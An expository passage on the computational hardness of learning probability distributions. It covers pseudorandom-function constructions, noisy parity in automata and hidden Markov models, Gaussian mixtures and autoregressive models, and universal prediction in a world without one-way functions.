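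With a cruder count, Kearns and colleagues find that H outputs a new correct pair with probability at least 1/(5n·2^ℓ). This is enough for the theorem, because if ℓ is at most a constant times log n, the probability is at least one over a polynomial in n. The attacker then passes noticeably more than half the time, which contradicts the pseudorandomness of f_k. For example, suppose n = 128 and the learner gets within 10 bits of the target. By the bound from Jensen's inequality, H produces a new correct pair at least once in about 1,024 runs on average, whereas blind guessing would find the right value once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. The attacker therefore passes the exam with probability at least about 0.5005.

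### Total variation distance

A small total variation distance is an easier goal than a small KL divergence, but a learner that aims only for this fails too. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) proves this, writing out in full an argument that Kearns and colleagues had only sketched. If a learner got within 1/n of the target distribution at least half the time, the attacker would pass the exam with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(7n) for large n.

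The definition of total variation distance gives a stronger bound. Suppose the learner has seen m pairs, and consider the event that a string consists of an input x not among them, followed by the correct value f_k(x). This event has probability at least 1 − m/2ⁿ under D_k and some probability q under H, so the total variation distance between D_k and H is at least 1 − m/2ⁿ − q. The term m/2ⁿ is negligible because an efficient learner sees only polynomially many pairs, and q is negligible for almost every key because otherwise the attacker would succeed. For almost every key, the distance is therefore close to 1, the maximum possible.

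This bound also shows why memorising the data doesn't help. Each stored pair is a valid output, but together they have almost no probability under D_k.

### A million samples at n = 128

If the keys, inputs and values are all 128 bits long and the learner receives 2²⁰ pairs (about a million), the chance that a fresh x appears in one of them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸, or about 3 in 10³³. With a trillion pairs, the chance is still only about 2⁻⁸⁸.

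The obvious hypothesis is uniform noise, which gives every 256-bit string a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The true probability of a correct pair is 2⁻¹²⁸, so the log loss is 256 bits for noise and 128 bits for the true distribution, a KL divergence of 128 bits. The total variation distance between the two is 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. Adding the stored pairs doesn't help. If the hypothesis outputs a stored pair half the time and noise otherwise, the probability of every unseen pair is halved, and the KL divergence rises to about 129 bits. If it outputs only stored pairs, the KL divergence is infinite. Yet without the key, no efficient test can distinguish noise from D_k.

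The data almost always contain enough information to identify the 128-bit key. A wrong key should agree with any given pair only about once in 2¹²⁸ cases, so two pairs are almost always enough to rule out every wrong key. A learner with unlimited time could find the right one by trying them all, but at a billion billion keys per second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

Anyone who has the key can perform all three tasks quickly. To generate a sample, we draw x and walk down the tree to compute f_k(x). To find the probability of a string, we compute f_k on its first half and compare the result with its second half. The probability is 2⁻¹²⁸ if they match and zero if they don't. To predict the next symbol, we give 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the first 128 bits, then compute f_k on those bits and read the remaining 128 off the result. Every target therefore has a small,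 perfect next-symbol predictor, and the only difficulty is finding it from samples, whereas in the earlier example, where the output f(x) of a one-way permutation came before x, no efficient predictor existed.

### Learners that output probabilities

The attack above runs H to get a sample, so it applies to generators. Theorem 17 also covers evaluators, and for them a simpler attack gives a stronger bound. Suppose a learner outputs an evaluator with an average loss of 192 bits on correct pairs, halfway between the losses of uniform noise (256) and the true distribution (128). At least one correct pair in seven must then have a loss below 224 bits, or the average would exceed 192. But the evaluator can give a probability above 2⁻²²⁴ to at most 2²²⁴ strings, since probabilities add up to 1. A random x followed by a random 128-bit string is one of these with probability at most 2⁻³².

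The attacker therefore names a random x as the exam input and uses the evaluator to compute the probability of x followed by each of the two strings. If exactly one of these probabilities is above 2⁻²²⁴, the attacker picks that string, and otherwise it guesses. It passes with probability at least about 1/2 + 1/14, or 57%. The same counting works for any fixed fraction of n. Once n is large, no efficient learner can find an evaluator whose KL divergence is below 99% of n, except with negligible probability, so uniform noise is close to the best it can do.

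The bound also covers next-symbol predictors, since each can serve as an evaluator. A language model trained on such pairs by any efficient method would still have a loss near 256 bits per pair, even though a model of modest size with a loss of 128 bits exists.

Both attacks still work if the learner may choose x instead of receiving random examples, because the attacker can ask for the value of f_k at any input and pass the answer on. Servedio recounts that Valiant made the same point about learning yes-or-no rules in his 1984 paper, soon after the invention of pseudorandom functions. A polynomial number of examples is enough to determine a rule computed by a pseudorandom function, but no efficient algorithm can learn it, even if the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can also ask for the answer at any input.

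### The order of the quantifiers

If one-way functions exist, there is a class of distributions D_k, all with efficient generators and evaluators, with the following property. For every polynomial-time learner, every polynomial p and all sufficiently large n, if the key k is uniformly random, the learner has a chance of less than 1/p(n) of outputting an efficient hypothesis whose total variation distance from D_k is less than 1 − 1/p(n).

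In this theorem we fix the learner before drawing the key. For every learner, almost all keys are hard, but no single key is hard for every learner, since an algorithm with k written into its code can output D_k. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to one particular person, whose distribution is fixed.

The theorem also applies to a model that was first trained on other data, provided that this earlier training was efficient and took place before the key was drawn. We can then count the earlier training as part of the learner, and nothing in the earlier data depends on the key. The theorem would not apply if that data included the key or other samples that reveal it.

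The claim also covers only one class, and other classes of samplable distributions are easy to learn, such as independent biased coins and OR-gate circuits. Kearns and colleagues could prove that learning a generator is hard only for the very broad class of all polynomial-size circuits, although under other assumptions it is hard to learn an evaluator for much simpler sources. The claim holds "once n is large enough", so it gives no guarantee for 128-bit keys. For those we have to assume a concrete limit on what a feasible attack can achieve. For instance, if no feasible attack finds the value of f_k at a new input with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then no feasible learner can output a generator with an average KL divergence much below 100 bits.

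### A class that only a quantum computer can learn

Whether a class is hard to learn also depends on whether the learner is classical or quantum. Sweke and colleagues constructed a class that a quantum computer can learn exactly from a single sample but that, under a standard assumption, no efficient classical algorithm can learn.

The construction uses a prime p for which q = (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The nonzero squares modulo p form a group of q numbers, and the powers of any member g other than 1 run through the whole group. Computing a power g^b is quick. Recovering the exponent b is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a fast classical method for it when p is large and well chosen. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is that no efficient classical algorithm given g, g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random member of the group.

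This assumption gives a pseudorandom generator. We publish g and g^a, choose a secret exponent b as the seed, and output g^b and g^(ab). The generator turns one secret number into two that look random, so we can use it in the tree. A left turn replaces b with g^b, and a right turn replaces it with g^(ab). The result has to serve as an exponent at the next level, so Sweke and colleagues convert each group member into a number no larger than q by subtracting any member larger than q from p. This conversion gives different group members different numbers.

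With p = 23, g = 2 and a = 3, the public numbers are 2 and 8. Let the key be 5 and the path be right, then left. The right turn gives 8⁵, which leaves remainder 16 when divided by 23. Since 16 is more than 11, we replace it with 23 − 16 = 7. The left turn gives 2⁷, which leaves remainder 13, and we replace this with 23 − 13 = 10, the value of the function.

A quantum computer can go back up the tree because it can compute discrete logarithms efficiently. The sample contains the path, the final value 10 and the public numbers. The original group member was either 10 or 13, and it must be 13 because only 13 is a square modulo 23. The last turn was to the left, so 2 raised to the previous number gives 13 modulo 23, and the previous number is 7. That 7 came from 16, because 16 is a square modulo 23 and 7 is not. The first turn was to the right, so 8 raised to the key gives 16 modulo 23, and the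 key is 5. With the key, the learner has an exact generator from a single sample.

The tree is necessary here because a simpler source that relies on the same assumption would be easy to learn to sample from. Suppose a source draws a random group member x and outputs x and x^k for a secret exponent k. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, the values x^k look random when the inputs are random, so no efficient classical learner can find a good evaluator. But a classical learner can generate new samples without finding k by raising both numbers in a single old sample to the same random power. For example, modulo 23 with k = 3, raising both numbers in the pair (2, 8) to the fourth power gives (16, 2), and 16³ leaves remainder 2. Unless x is 1, the new pairs have exactly the right distribution.

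A generator chooses which x to output, so the function has to be unpredictable even at inputs an attacker picks. Pseudorandomness on random inputs doesn't guarantee this. Sweke and colleagues discuss whether functions with only this weaker property could still give distributions that are hard to generate. The source that outputs x and x^k shows that some do not.

The quantum learner receives classical samples, so its advantage comes entirely from faster computation. Sweke and colleagues expect it to need a large, error-corrected quantum computer. If we build the tree from a generator that resists quantum attacks, quantum learners would fail too, because an attacker with a quantum computer could use a successful learner to pass the exam, which would contradict the security of the function.

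## Hidden states in automata, Markov models and neural networks

Each distribution D_k contains a pseudorandom function, which takes a fairly elaborate circuit to compute. Many models of language and behaviour are far simpler. A probabilistic automaton, for example, moves between a limited number of states and outputs one symbol at each move. Kearns and colleagues proved that even some small automata are hard to learn with an evaluator. Their proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called parity with noise, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

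### Parity with noise

A secret set S contains some of the positions in an n-bit string. Each example consists of a random string and a label bit, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s at the positions in S. The learner has to find S.

Suppose the strings have three bits and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 belongs to S and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ and s₃ likewise. The examples give three equations modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0): s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and S contains positions 1 and 3. For n-bit strings, this method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps, and slightly more than n examples are almost always enough to determine S.

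In parity with noise, each label flips independently with probability η, say 0.1. If the label of 111 flips, the same steps give s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, which is wrong about all three positions. A learner can still pick n examples, solve for S and check the answer on other examples, but an attempt works only if none of the n labels flipped. At n = 128, about one attempt in 700,000 would succeed, so a laptop could find S. At n = 1,000, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Roughly 2,000 examples contain enough information to identify S, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets to test.

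The best known general algorithm comes from Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman. Adding two examples bit by bit, modulo 2, gives another valid example with a less reliable label. With η = 0.1, the label of a sum of two examples is wrong 18% of the time, and the label of a sum of 16 is wrong about 48.6% of the time. The algorithm sorts the examples by their first block of bits and adds pairs that agree on that block, which leaves only zeros there. It repeats this block by block until some sums have a single 1 left, at position i. The label of such a sum weakly indicates whether i belongs to S, and the majority label over enough of these sums is right. Longer blocks require more examples, because matching pairs are rarer, while shorter blocks require more additions, which make the labels less reliable. The best block length gives a running time of 2 to the power of a constant times n/log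 n, which is faster than trying every set but far from polynomial.

The problem is hard only if S is large. If S has three positions out of 1,000, there are about 166 million candidates, and a computer can test them all. A large S is hard to find because if we leave out even one of its positions, the remaining bits and the label are independent fair coin tosses. Counting how often symbols occur together therefore helps only if the counts include the label and every position in S.

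### The two-track automaton

Theorem 16 of Kearns and colleagues encodes this problem in an automaton that generates strings. The automaton has two tracks, numbered 0 and 1, and starts on track 0. It outputs n fair coin tosses and switches tracks whenever it outputs a 1 at a position in S, so the track number is always the parity of the bits output so far at positions in S. It then outputs the track number with probability 1 − η and the opposite bit with probability η.

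Let S again contain positions 1 and 3, with n = 3 and η = 0.1. If the automaton outputs 101, it crosses to track 1 after the first bit, stays there for the second and returns to track 0 after the third. The fourth bit, the label, is then 0 with probability 0.9. The string 1010 has probability 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125, and 1011 has probability 0.0125. For strings of 1,000 random bits and a label, about 2,000 states are enough.

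The automaton serves as a generator, an evaluator and a next-symbol predictor, because anyone who has it can follow its path from the output. Someone who has only the strings can't follow the path, because they don't know where the automaton changes tracks.

We could find S using even a moderately good evaluator. Given a string x, we use the evaluator to compute the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1, and guess that the more probable label is the parity. When this guess is wrong, the evaluator has given the correct label at most half of the two strings' combined probability. Its excess loss on that label is then at least that of a fair coin, which is about 0.531 bits for η = 0.1, as with the biased coin earlier. An evaluator with a KL divergence of 0.053 bits can therefore guess wrongly on at most 10% of strings. To test whether position i belongs to S, we take a random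 string, flip bit i and see whether the guess changes. Both guesses are right at least 80% of the time, and when they are, they differ exactly if i is in S. Repeating this with a hundred random strings per position is enough to find S almost certainly. An efficient learner that outputs good evaluators would therefore solve parity with noise.

The same is true of next-symbol predictors, but the error is much smaller than with pseudorandom functions. The uniform distribution differs from the target only in the label, so the KL divergence is 0.531 bits and the total variation distance is 0.4, whereas for D_k the KL divergence was n bits and the distance almost 1. The losses add up if the automaton returns to the start after each label and keeps the same S. After 1,000 rounds it has written about a million symbols, and under the noisy parity assumption an efficient predictor has a total excess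 loss of about 531 bits. That is 0.0005 bits per symbol, which is easy to overlook in an average loss.

### Hidden Markov models

Anyone who knows the two-track automaton's transitions can work out its path from its output. This may be impossible in a hidden Markov model, because different paths can produce the same text. The model moves at random from one hidden state to the next, and each state emits a symbol at random with its own probabilities.

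Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a hidden Markov model from samples if its transition and emission matrices are invertible, with determinants that are not too close to zero. The transition matrix contains the probabilities of moving between states, and the emission matrix contains the probabilities of emitting each symbol from each state. Without this condition, learning the model is as hard as learning parity with noise.

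The two-track process fails the condition. At a position in S, the process ends up on either track with probability 1/2, whichever track it was on before, so all four entries of the transition matrix are 1/2 and its determinant is zero. Both tracks also emit the same fair coin tosses until the last symbol. The algorithm of Mossel and Roch works out the hidden states from the joint frequencies of a few symbols at a time, and here those frequencies are the same for every large S. Any model with more hidden states than symbols also fails the condition, although it may still be easy to learn another way.

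*On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources* (2009) replaces the automaton with a quantum device that has 4(n + 1) states and produces the same noisy examples, so learning its output distribution is hard under the same assumption.

### Simple classes that are hard to generate

Theorem 16 does not cover learners that output a generator. Its proof queries the evaluator on strings we choose, but we cannot choose which strings a generator outputs. Running a good generator for the two-track automaton would only give us more noisy examples like those we can already get from the source. Kearns and colleagues left open whether the automata are hard to learn with a generator, and nobody appears to have settled the question since.

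Noise defeats at least one simple shortcut. Without noise, a learner can store some examples and add up random subsets of them to get perfect new examples. With noise, a learner that has stored a million examples with n = 1,000 has to add about 66 of them at a time to reach all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the label of such a sum is right only about 50.00002% of the time.

The same asymmetry appears with pseudorandom functions. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022) proves that any weak pseudorandom function, which only has to look random at random inputs, gives a class of distributions for which learning an evaluator is hard. Weak pseudorandomness does not always make learning a generator hard, as the source that outputs x and x^k showed.

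Later researchers did use digital signatures to prove that some simple classes are hard to generate. De and colleagues studied distributions that give equal probability to every string satisfying some rule. One kind of rule is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or their negations by "or". Such a list can describe any program that checks signatures if we add a variable for the output of each logic gate and a few clauses that force this variable to have the right value. If every message has exactly one valid signature, the solutions of the list correspond one to one to the signed messages, so generating new solutions again amounts to forgery.

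De and colleagues assume a variant of the RSA assumption in which even attackers with much more than polynomial time fail. They conclude that no learner with comparable time can get the total variation distance noticeably below 1. They prove the same for lists of clauses of the form "x₁ or x₂", with no negations. Setting every variable to 1 solves any such list, but in their construction the solutions that encode signatures outnumber all the others by an exponential factor, so a random solution almost certainly contains a signature.

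De and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns to generate strings that pass a single weighted threshold, meaning that the weights of their 1s add up to at least a certain number. If the strings have to pass two such thresholds, learning to generate them is as hard as forging signatures.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, describe a class of rules for which efficient algorithms can find a rule that fits any set of labelled examples, count the strings that satisfy a known rule and sample from them. Even so, if a suitable signature scheme exists, no efficient algorithm that receives only satisfying strings can learn to generate new ones. They also give a class, built from pseudorandom functions, that is easy to learn to sample from, even though predicting labels one at a time is hard when an adversary chooses the examples.

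*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) shows that learning to sample can be hard even when nothing is hidden from the learner. An Ising model is a distribution over many spins, each +1 or −1, in which a strength for each pair of spins and a bias for each spin determine the probability of every configuration. Earlier hardness proofs for related models relied on hidden variables, which influence the sample but don't appear in it. In Risteski and Vuong's models, every spin is visible and the learner receives all the strengths and biases. The learner can therefore compute how much more probable one configuration is than another, but it still can't efficiently generate new typical ones.

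This is again because a typical configuration contains a signed message. The signatures rely on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b in a suitable group. Risteski and Vuong prove that the output of any efficient learner almost always either repeats a message from the training data or belongs to a set of configurations that the true model almost never produces. An efficient test can detect both failures, whereas for D_k, uniform noise passes every efficient test.

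They also show where the difficulty begins. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of strengths differ by less than 1, which roughly means that the spins influence each other weakly, earlier algorithms can learn to sample efficiently. If the bound on this difference is raised even slightly above 1, some of the models it allows are hard.

### Gaussian mixtures and neural networks

Similar results hold for continuous data. A Gaussian mixture picks one of several bell-shaped clouds at random and outputs a random point from it. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang (2020) proved that no algorithm can estimate the density of every such mixture in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of clouds, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.

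Researchers call the hard mixtures "Gaussian pancakes". The points follow a bell curve in every direction except a secret one, along which they form thin, evenly spaced layers. In two dimensions the layers would be visible as stripes, but in 1,000 dimensions a randomly chosen viewing direction is almost at right angles to the secret one, so the layers blur into a bell curve. A good density estimate would reveal the layers, because it would give the sampled points a higher average density than a plain Gaussian does.

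The 2020 proof needs the number of clouds to grow roughly as √n, while polynomial-time algorithms exist for any constant number. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) narrowed this gap by proving hardness for n^ε clouds, for any fixed ε above 0. It assumes that "learning with errors" is hard. This problem resembles parity with noise, but the equations hold modulo a larger number, and every equation has a small error instead of a few being wrong. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on this problem, so the assumption has had a good deal of scrutiny. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), if the assumption holds even against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time, pancakes remain hard when the spacing parameter, which sets the number of layers, grows only slightly faster than log n.

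These results are about density estimates, so they apply to evaluators. Chewi and colleagues posed the corresponding question for generators as an open problem in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025). Risteski and Vuong note that their own work answers it for Ising models but not for Gaussian mixtures.

The evidence for simple neural networks is weaker. Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, studied networks that turn random numbers from a bell curve into data, as some image generators do. Each output comes from a single hidden layer with about log d neurons, where d is the number of random inputs. Chen, Li and Li proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a distribution close to the network's output.

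A statistical-query algorithm can query only averages over the distribution, not individual examples, and each answer may contain a small error. Kalavasis and colleagues note that this model captures most well-known machine-learning algorithms. It excludes Gaussian elimination, which quickly solves parity without noise. That problem is provably hard for statistical-query algorithms, because the average that tests whether S equals a candidate set is zero for every wrong candidate, however close, and there are 2ⁿ candidates. The theorem about networks therefore rules out a large family of methods, but an algorithm outside that family could still succeed. The results for Gaussian mixtures cover more, because they apply to every efficient algorithm as long as the cryptographic assumption holds.

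### When the learner can choose the beginning

So far the learner has received only finished strings. Parity with noise becomes easy if the learner can choose the beginning of a string and repeatedly sample completions of it. To test whether position i belongs to S, the learner sets bit i to 1 and the other n − 1 random bits to 0, then samples the label 25 times and takes the majority. For n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, testing every position takes 25,000 samples, and the chance of any error in S is below one in a thousand.

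Sham Kakade, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied this kind of access for hidden Markov models in 2023. If the learner can query the exact probabilities of continuations, it can approximate any hidden Markov model in polynomial time. If it can only sample continuations, how efficiently it can learn depends on a property of the model called fidelity. This second guarantee covers models that are cryptographically hard to learn from complete strings alone.

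Automata that accept or reject strings behave in much the same way. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) recounts that in 1987 Dana Angluin gave an efficient algorithm that learns any deterministic automaton if it can ask whether strings of its choice are accepted and receives a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. Daniely and Vardi proved that, under a cryptographic assumption about very simple pseudorandom generators, no efficient algorithm given only random labelled strings can predict the labels of new strings even slightly better than guessing.

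Choosing the beginning doesn't help with D_k, because pseudorandom functions remain secure even when an attacker chooses their inputs. It isn't possible with a person, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state.

### When the learner sees the intermediate steps

The learner can also benefit from seeing the source's intermediate outputs. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, compare learners that see every symbol a model generates with learners that see only the last one. Their model generates one bit at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum of the last d bits, then converts the sum into the probability that the next bit is 1.

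To hide a parity in this model, they choose weights and a prompt such that the first bits it generates count the 1s of x at the secret positions. The k-th bit is 1 if there are at least k such 1s, and 0 otherwise. The model then computes the parity as the alternating sum of these bits and outputs it with noise. For instance, if three secret positions hold a 1, the first bits are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and their alternating sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the parity is odd.

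A learner that sees only the prompt and the last bit gets an example of parity with noise. If that problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the last bit to within some fixed accuracy, whatever form its predictor takes. A learner that also sees the intermediate steps can read off the exact count. Each count gives a linear equation in whole numbers with almost no noise, so elimination finds S. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove more generally that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every model of this type from complete sequences, for any distribution of prompts.

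The number of examples needed differs far less than the computing time. When the model generates d² bits, a learner needs about d/ε complete sequences or d²/ε final bits, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a KL divergence of ε. The paper is a preprint. Doron-Arad and colleagues used ChatGPT to construct many of the proofs, then checked them themselves. The parity construction is simple enough to verify by hand.

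They built on work by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues, who introduced a version without randomness in 2025 and proved a similar hardness result for learning from final answers. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, weakened the assumption to the existence of one-way functions. Their model is a single neuron that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of earlier bits exceeds a threshold, and then reads its own output. Given enough steps, the neuron can carry out any computation that a circuit can, with only a polynomial increase in work. It can therefore compute a pseudorandom function, so no efficient learner that sees only prompts and final answers, and not the steps in between, can do noticeably better than guessing.

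Intermediate steps also help with standard training methods. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single training update if the data include the parities of smaller groups of the secret bits. Without these partial results, gradient-based training takes far longer. Their lower bound applies only to gradient methods, since elimination solves the same noiseless problem.

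Even the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali would be easy to learn if the examples showed intermediate steps. Suppose each example showed the first step of the path through the tree, which is G₀(k) or G₁(k) depending on the first bit of x. A learner would need one example in which x begins with 0 and one in which it begins with 1, which takes three examples on average. Every leaf lies below one of these two nodes, so the learner could then compute f_k at every input without finding k.

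## If one-way functions did not exist, a universal predictor would work

Every hardness proof so far assumes that one-way functions exist, or something stronger. This assumption is necessary, because if one-way functions did not exist, a single efficient algorithm could learn to imitate almost any efficiently samplable source, even without any information about how the source works. The algorithm is a fast version of an older method that is correct but far too slow.

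### A mixture over all keys

The source D_k has a secret 128-bit key k and outputs a random 128-bit input x followed by f_k(x). A predictor with unlimited time could give all 2¹²⁸ keys equal weight and average their predictions, then discard every key that disagrees with each new sample. On the first sample, only a few of the 2¹²⁸ keys predict the right value, so the predictor loses about 127 bits on f_k(x). As we saw, two samples are almost always enough to rule out every wrong key, and from then on the predictor predicts f_k(x) exactly.

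The total loss on the values is −log₂ of the fraction of keys that remain consistent with the samples. The true key always remains, so the total loss never exceeds 128 bits, even after a million samples. A predictor that treats the values as uniform noise loses 128 bits on every sample.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar mixture of computer programs instead of keys. A d-bit program gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵈ, so shorter programs count for more. If some d-bit program generates the source, the mixture's total excess loss is at most about d bits, by the same argument. This predictor doesn't need a list of candidate keys or a description of the pseudorandom function, because the mixture already includes every program that could be the source. But no algorithm can compute it exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print anything more. Limiting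 how long the programs run removes this obstacle, but the direct method still has to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, which is the search that would take ten trillion years.

### Universal extrapolation

A universal machine is a machine that can run any program. If we give it t random bits as its program and data and stop it after t steps, whatever it has printed is a sample from the time-bounded universal distribution, Qₜ. Qₜ(x) is the probability that the machine prints exactly x. Sampling from Qₜ is easy, since it takes t coin tosses and t steps.

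Predicting with Qₜ is harder. Universal extrapolation means drawing the k bits that follow a given string x from Qₜ, conditional on the output beginning with x. We could run random programs with a time limit until one's output begins with x, but if x contains 100 random bits, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that universal extrapolation would be feasible if one-way functions did not exist, but left out the details. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied them in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world, not yet ruled out as our own, in which some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard on random instances but one-way functions don't exist.

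The extrapolator works by inverting the universal machine. Let F take t random bits r, run the machine on them and return the first |x| bits of its output. F is quick to compute, so if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can take x and find some r with F(r) = x. The extrapolator then runs the machine on this r and outputs the k bits that come after x.

The inverter must choose r at random from all those that work. If x is a string of ten 1s, many of the programs that print it go on printing 1s, while others stop or switch to something else. An inverter that always picked a program that stops or switches would return a valid r every time, but every prediction would be bad. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had proved that this stronger kind of inversion is also possible if one-way functions do not exist.

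Hirahara and Nanashima also give a second construction, which counts programs. To count the values of r that lead to x, the algorithm runs the inverter to look for an r that leads to x and also has a given random hash. Suppose that 2⁴⁰ values of r lead to x and the hash is 45 bits long. About one hash in 32 then has a matching r, so the inverter succeeds about one time in 32, and multiplying 2⁴⁵ by this success rate gives the count. Dividing the count by 2ᵗ gives the probability that the output begins with x. As in the earlier method using alphabetical order, the ratio of two such probabilities is the chance of the next bit.

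The counting method works for any efficiently samplable distribution, not only Qₜ. Without one-way functions, anyone with a generator would also have an evaluator accurate to within any chosen percentage on almost all the strings the generator produces. This would hold for the OR-gate circuits too, although computing their exact probabilities on the hardest strings would still be #P-hard.

These results assume that no efficiently computable function is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths. This is slightly stronger than assuming that no one-way functions exist in the usual sense, because those must be hard to invert at every sufficiently large length. Under the weaker assumption, the same algorithms would still work at infinitely many lengths.

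### Alice, Bob and Eve

In *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), Naor and Rothblum asked how long an eavesdropper needs to watch someone before she can impersonate him. Alice and Bob share a random secret, which Alice uses to recognise Bob. Eve, the eavesdropper, sees everything Bob says to Alice and knows the algorithms they use, including how they choose secrets, but not the secret itself.

Bob's public state is the conversation so far, and his secret state begins as the shared secret. Each time he speaks, his algorithm uses both states and some fresh random bits to produce a new public state and a new secret state. His memory can be any size, and his behaviour can change completely from one message to the next. The distributions in the earlier sections are a special case in which the secret state never changes.

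At some point Eve stops watching and outputs a distribution for Bob's next message. Naor and Rothblum compare it with the distribution Alice would expect, given the shared secret and everything Bob has said. They don't compare it with the prediction of someone who can read Bob's current memory, because that might be impossible to match without the same access. If Bob tosses a coin on Monday, remembers the result and announces it on Tuesday, even Alice can do no better than 50–50 beforehand. Eve succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, her distribution is within total variation distance ε of Alice's.

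An Eve with unlimited time can list all possible secrets and weight each by how well it explains Bob's messages so far. If nearly all the weight is on secrets that lead to almost the same distribution for his next message, she can pick one of them at random and predict with it, and it will matter little if that secret is wrong. Otherwise, the likely secrets lead to different distributions, so she can expect to learn something from his next message about which one is right.

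For example, suppose two secrets remain possible and are equally likely. If Bob says yes with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, his answer gives Eve 0.53 bits of information about the secret on average. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it gives her 0.03 bits. If both probabilities are 0.5, she learns nothing, but she can already imitate him perfectly. Naor and Rothblum describe this as the converse of the idea behind zero-knowledge proofs, that a listener learns nothing from a message he could have produced himself.

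They prove that in any round in which Eve can't yet predict Bob, his next message reduces her uncertainty about the secret by at least ε²δ/32 bits on average. Her uncertainty about an s-bit secret is at most s bits, so the expected number of such rounds is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ she succeeds within 64s/(δ²ε²) rounds.

An efficient Eve can't keep a list of 2ˢ secrets, but if one-way functions don't exist, she can sample from the list without writing it down. A quickly computable function maps all the random bits (those that chose the secret and those that Bob used) to the public conversation. Inverting this function on the real conversation gives Eve random secrets, each drawn with its probability given that conversation.

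Eve also has to find out whether these secrets give similar predictions for the next message. To do this, she inverts another function, which tosses a coin to decide whether to generate the next message from one particular secret or from the average over all of them. If inverting the function lets her guess the coin from the message better than chance, that secret's prediction differs from the average. She repeats the test on many secrets. If almost all of their predictions are close to the average, she stops and uses one of the secrets. Otherwise, she waits for another message.

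If one-way functions do exist, Bob can prevent an efficient Eve from learning to impersonate him. His secret can be the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and each message can be the next n bits of its output. Alice can compute every message in advance, but no efficient Eve can distinguish them from coin tosses. So an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

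It follows that any efficient process that is hard to impersonate in this sense can be turned into a one-way function. This applies to natural processes as well as to the cryptographic examples in the earlier sections, which may look contrived.

The paper's introduction gives a bound on the order of s/(δ²ε²) rounds for both kinds of Eve, but the theorem about the efficient Eve has ε⁴ instead of ε², and Hirahara and Nanashima also cite it in that form. With a 1,000-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, the proven upper bounds are 640 million rounds for an unlimited Eve and about 8 × 10¹⁴ for an efficient one. Naor and Rothblum suspected that their analysis could be improved.

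### A learner that needs no description of Bob

Unlike Naor and Rothblum's Eve, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner doesn't have to know how Bob works. It picks a random round, feeds everything Bob has said up to then to the universal extrapolator, and uses the continuation to imitate his next message. If one-way functions don't exist, on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations are enough.

The proof begins with a property called domination. Suppose a d-bit program, which includes the secret, describes Bob completely. A random program for the universal machine begins with this description with probability at least 2^(−cd), where c is a constant that depends only on the machine. When this happens, the remaining random bits serve as Bob's coin tosses, and the machine behaves exactly like Bob. Every record of his messages is therefore at least 2^(−cd) times as probable under Qₜ as under Bob. This means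 that the log loss of Qₜ over the entire record exceeds that of Bob's true distribution by at most cd bits, so the KL divergence is at most cd.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole records is the sum of the expected divergences at each message, given the messages before it. This sum is at most cd bits, so the average divergence over m rounds is at most cd/m, which becomes small as m grows. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence at a given round implies a small total variation distance at that round.

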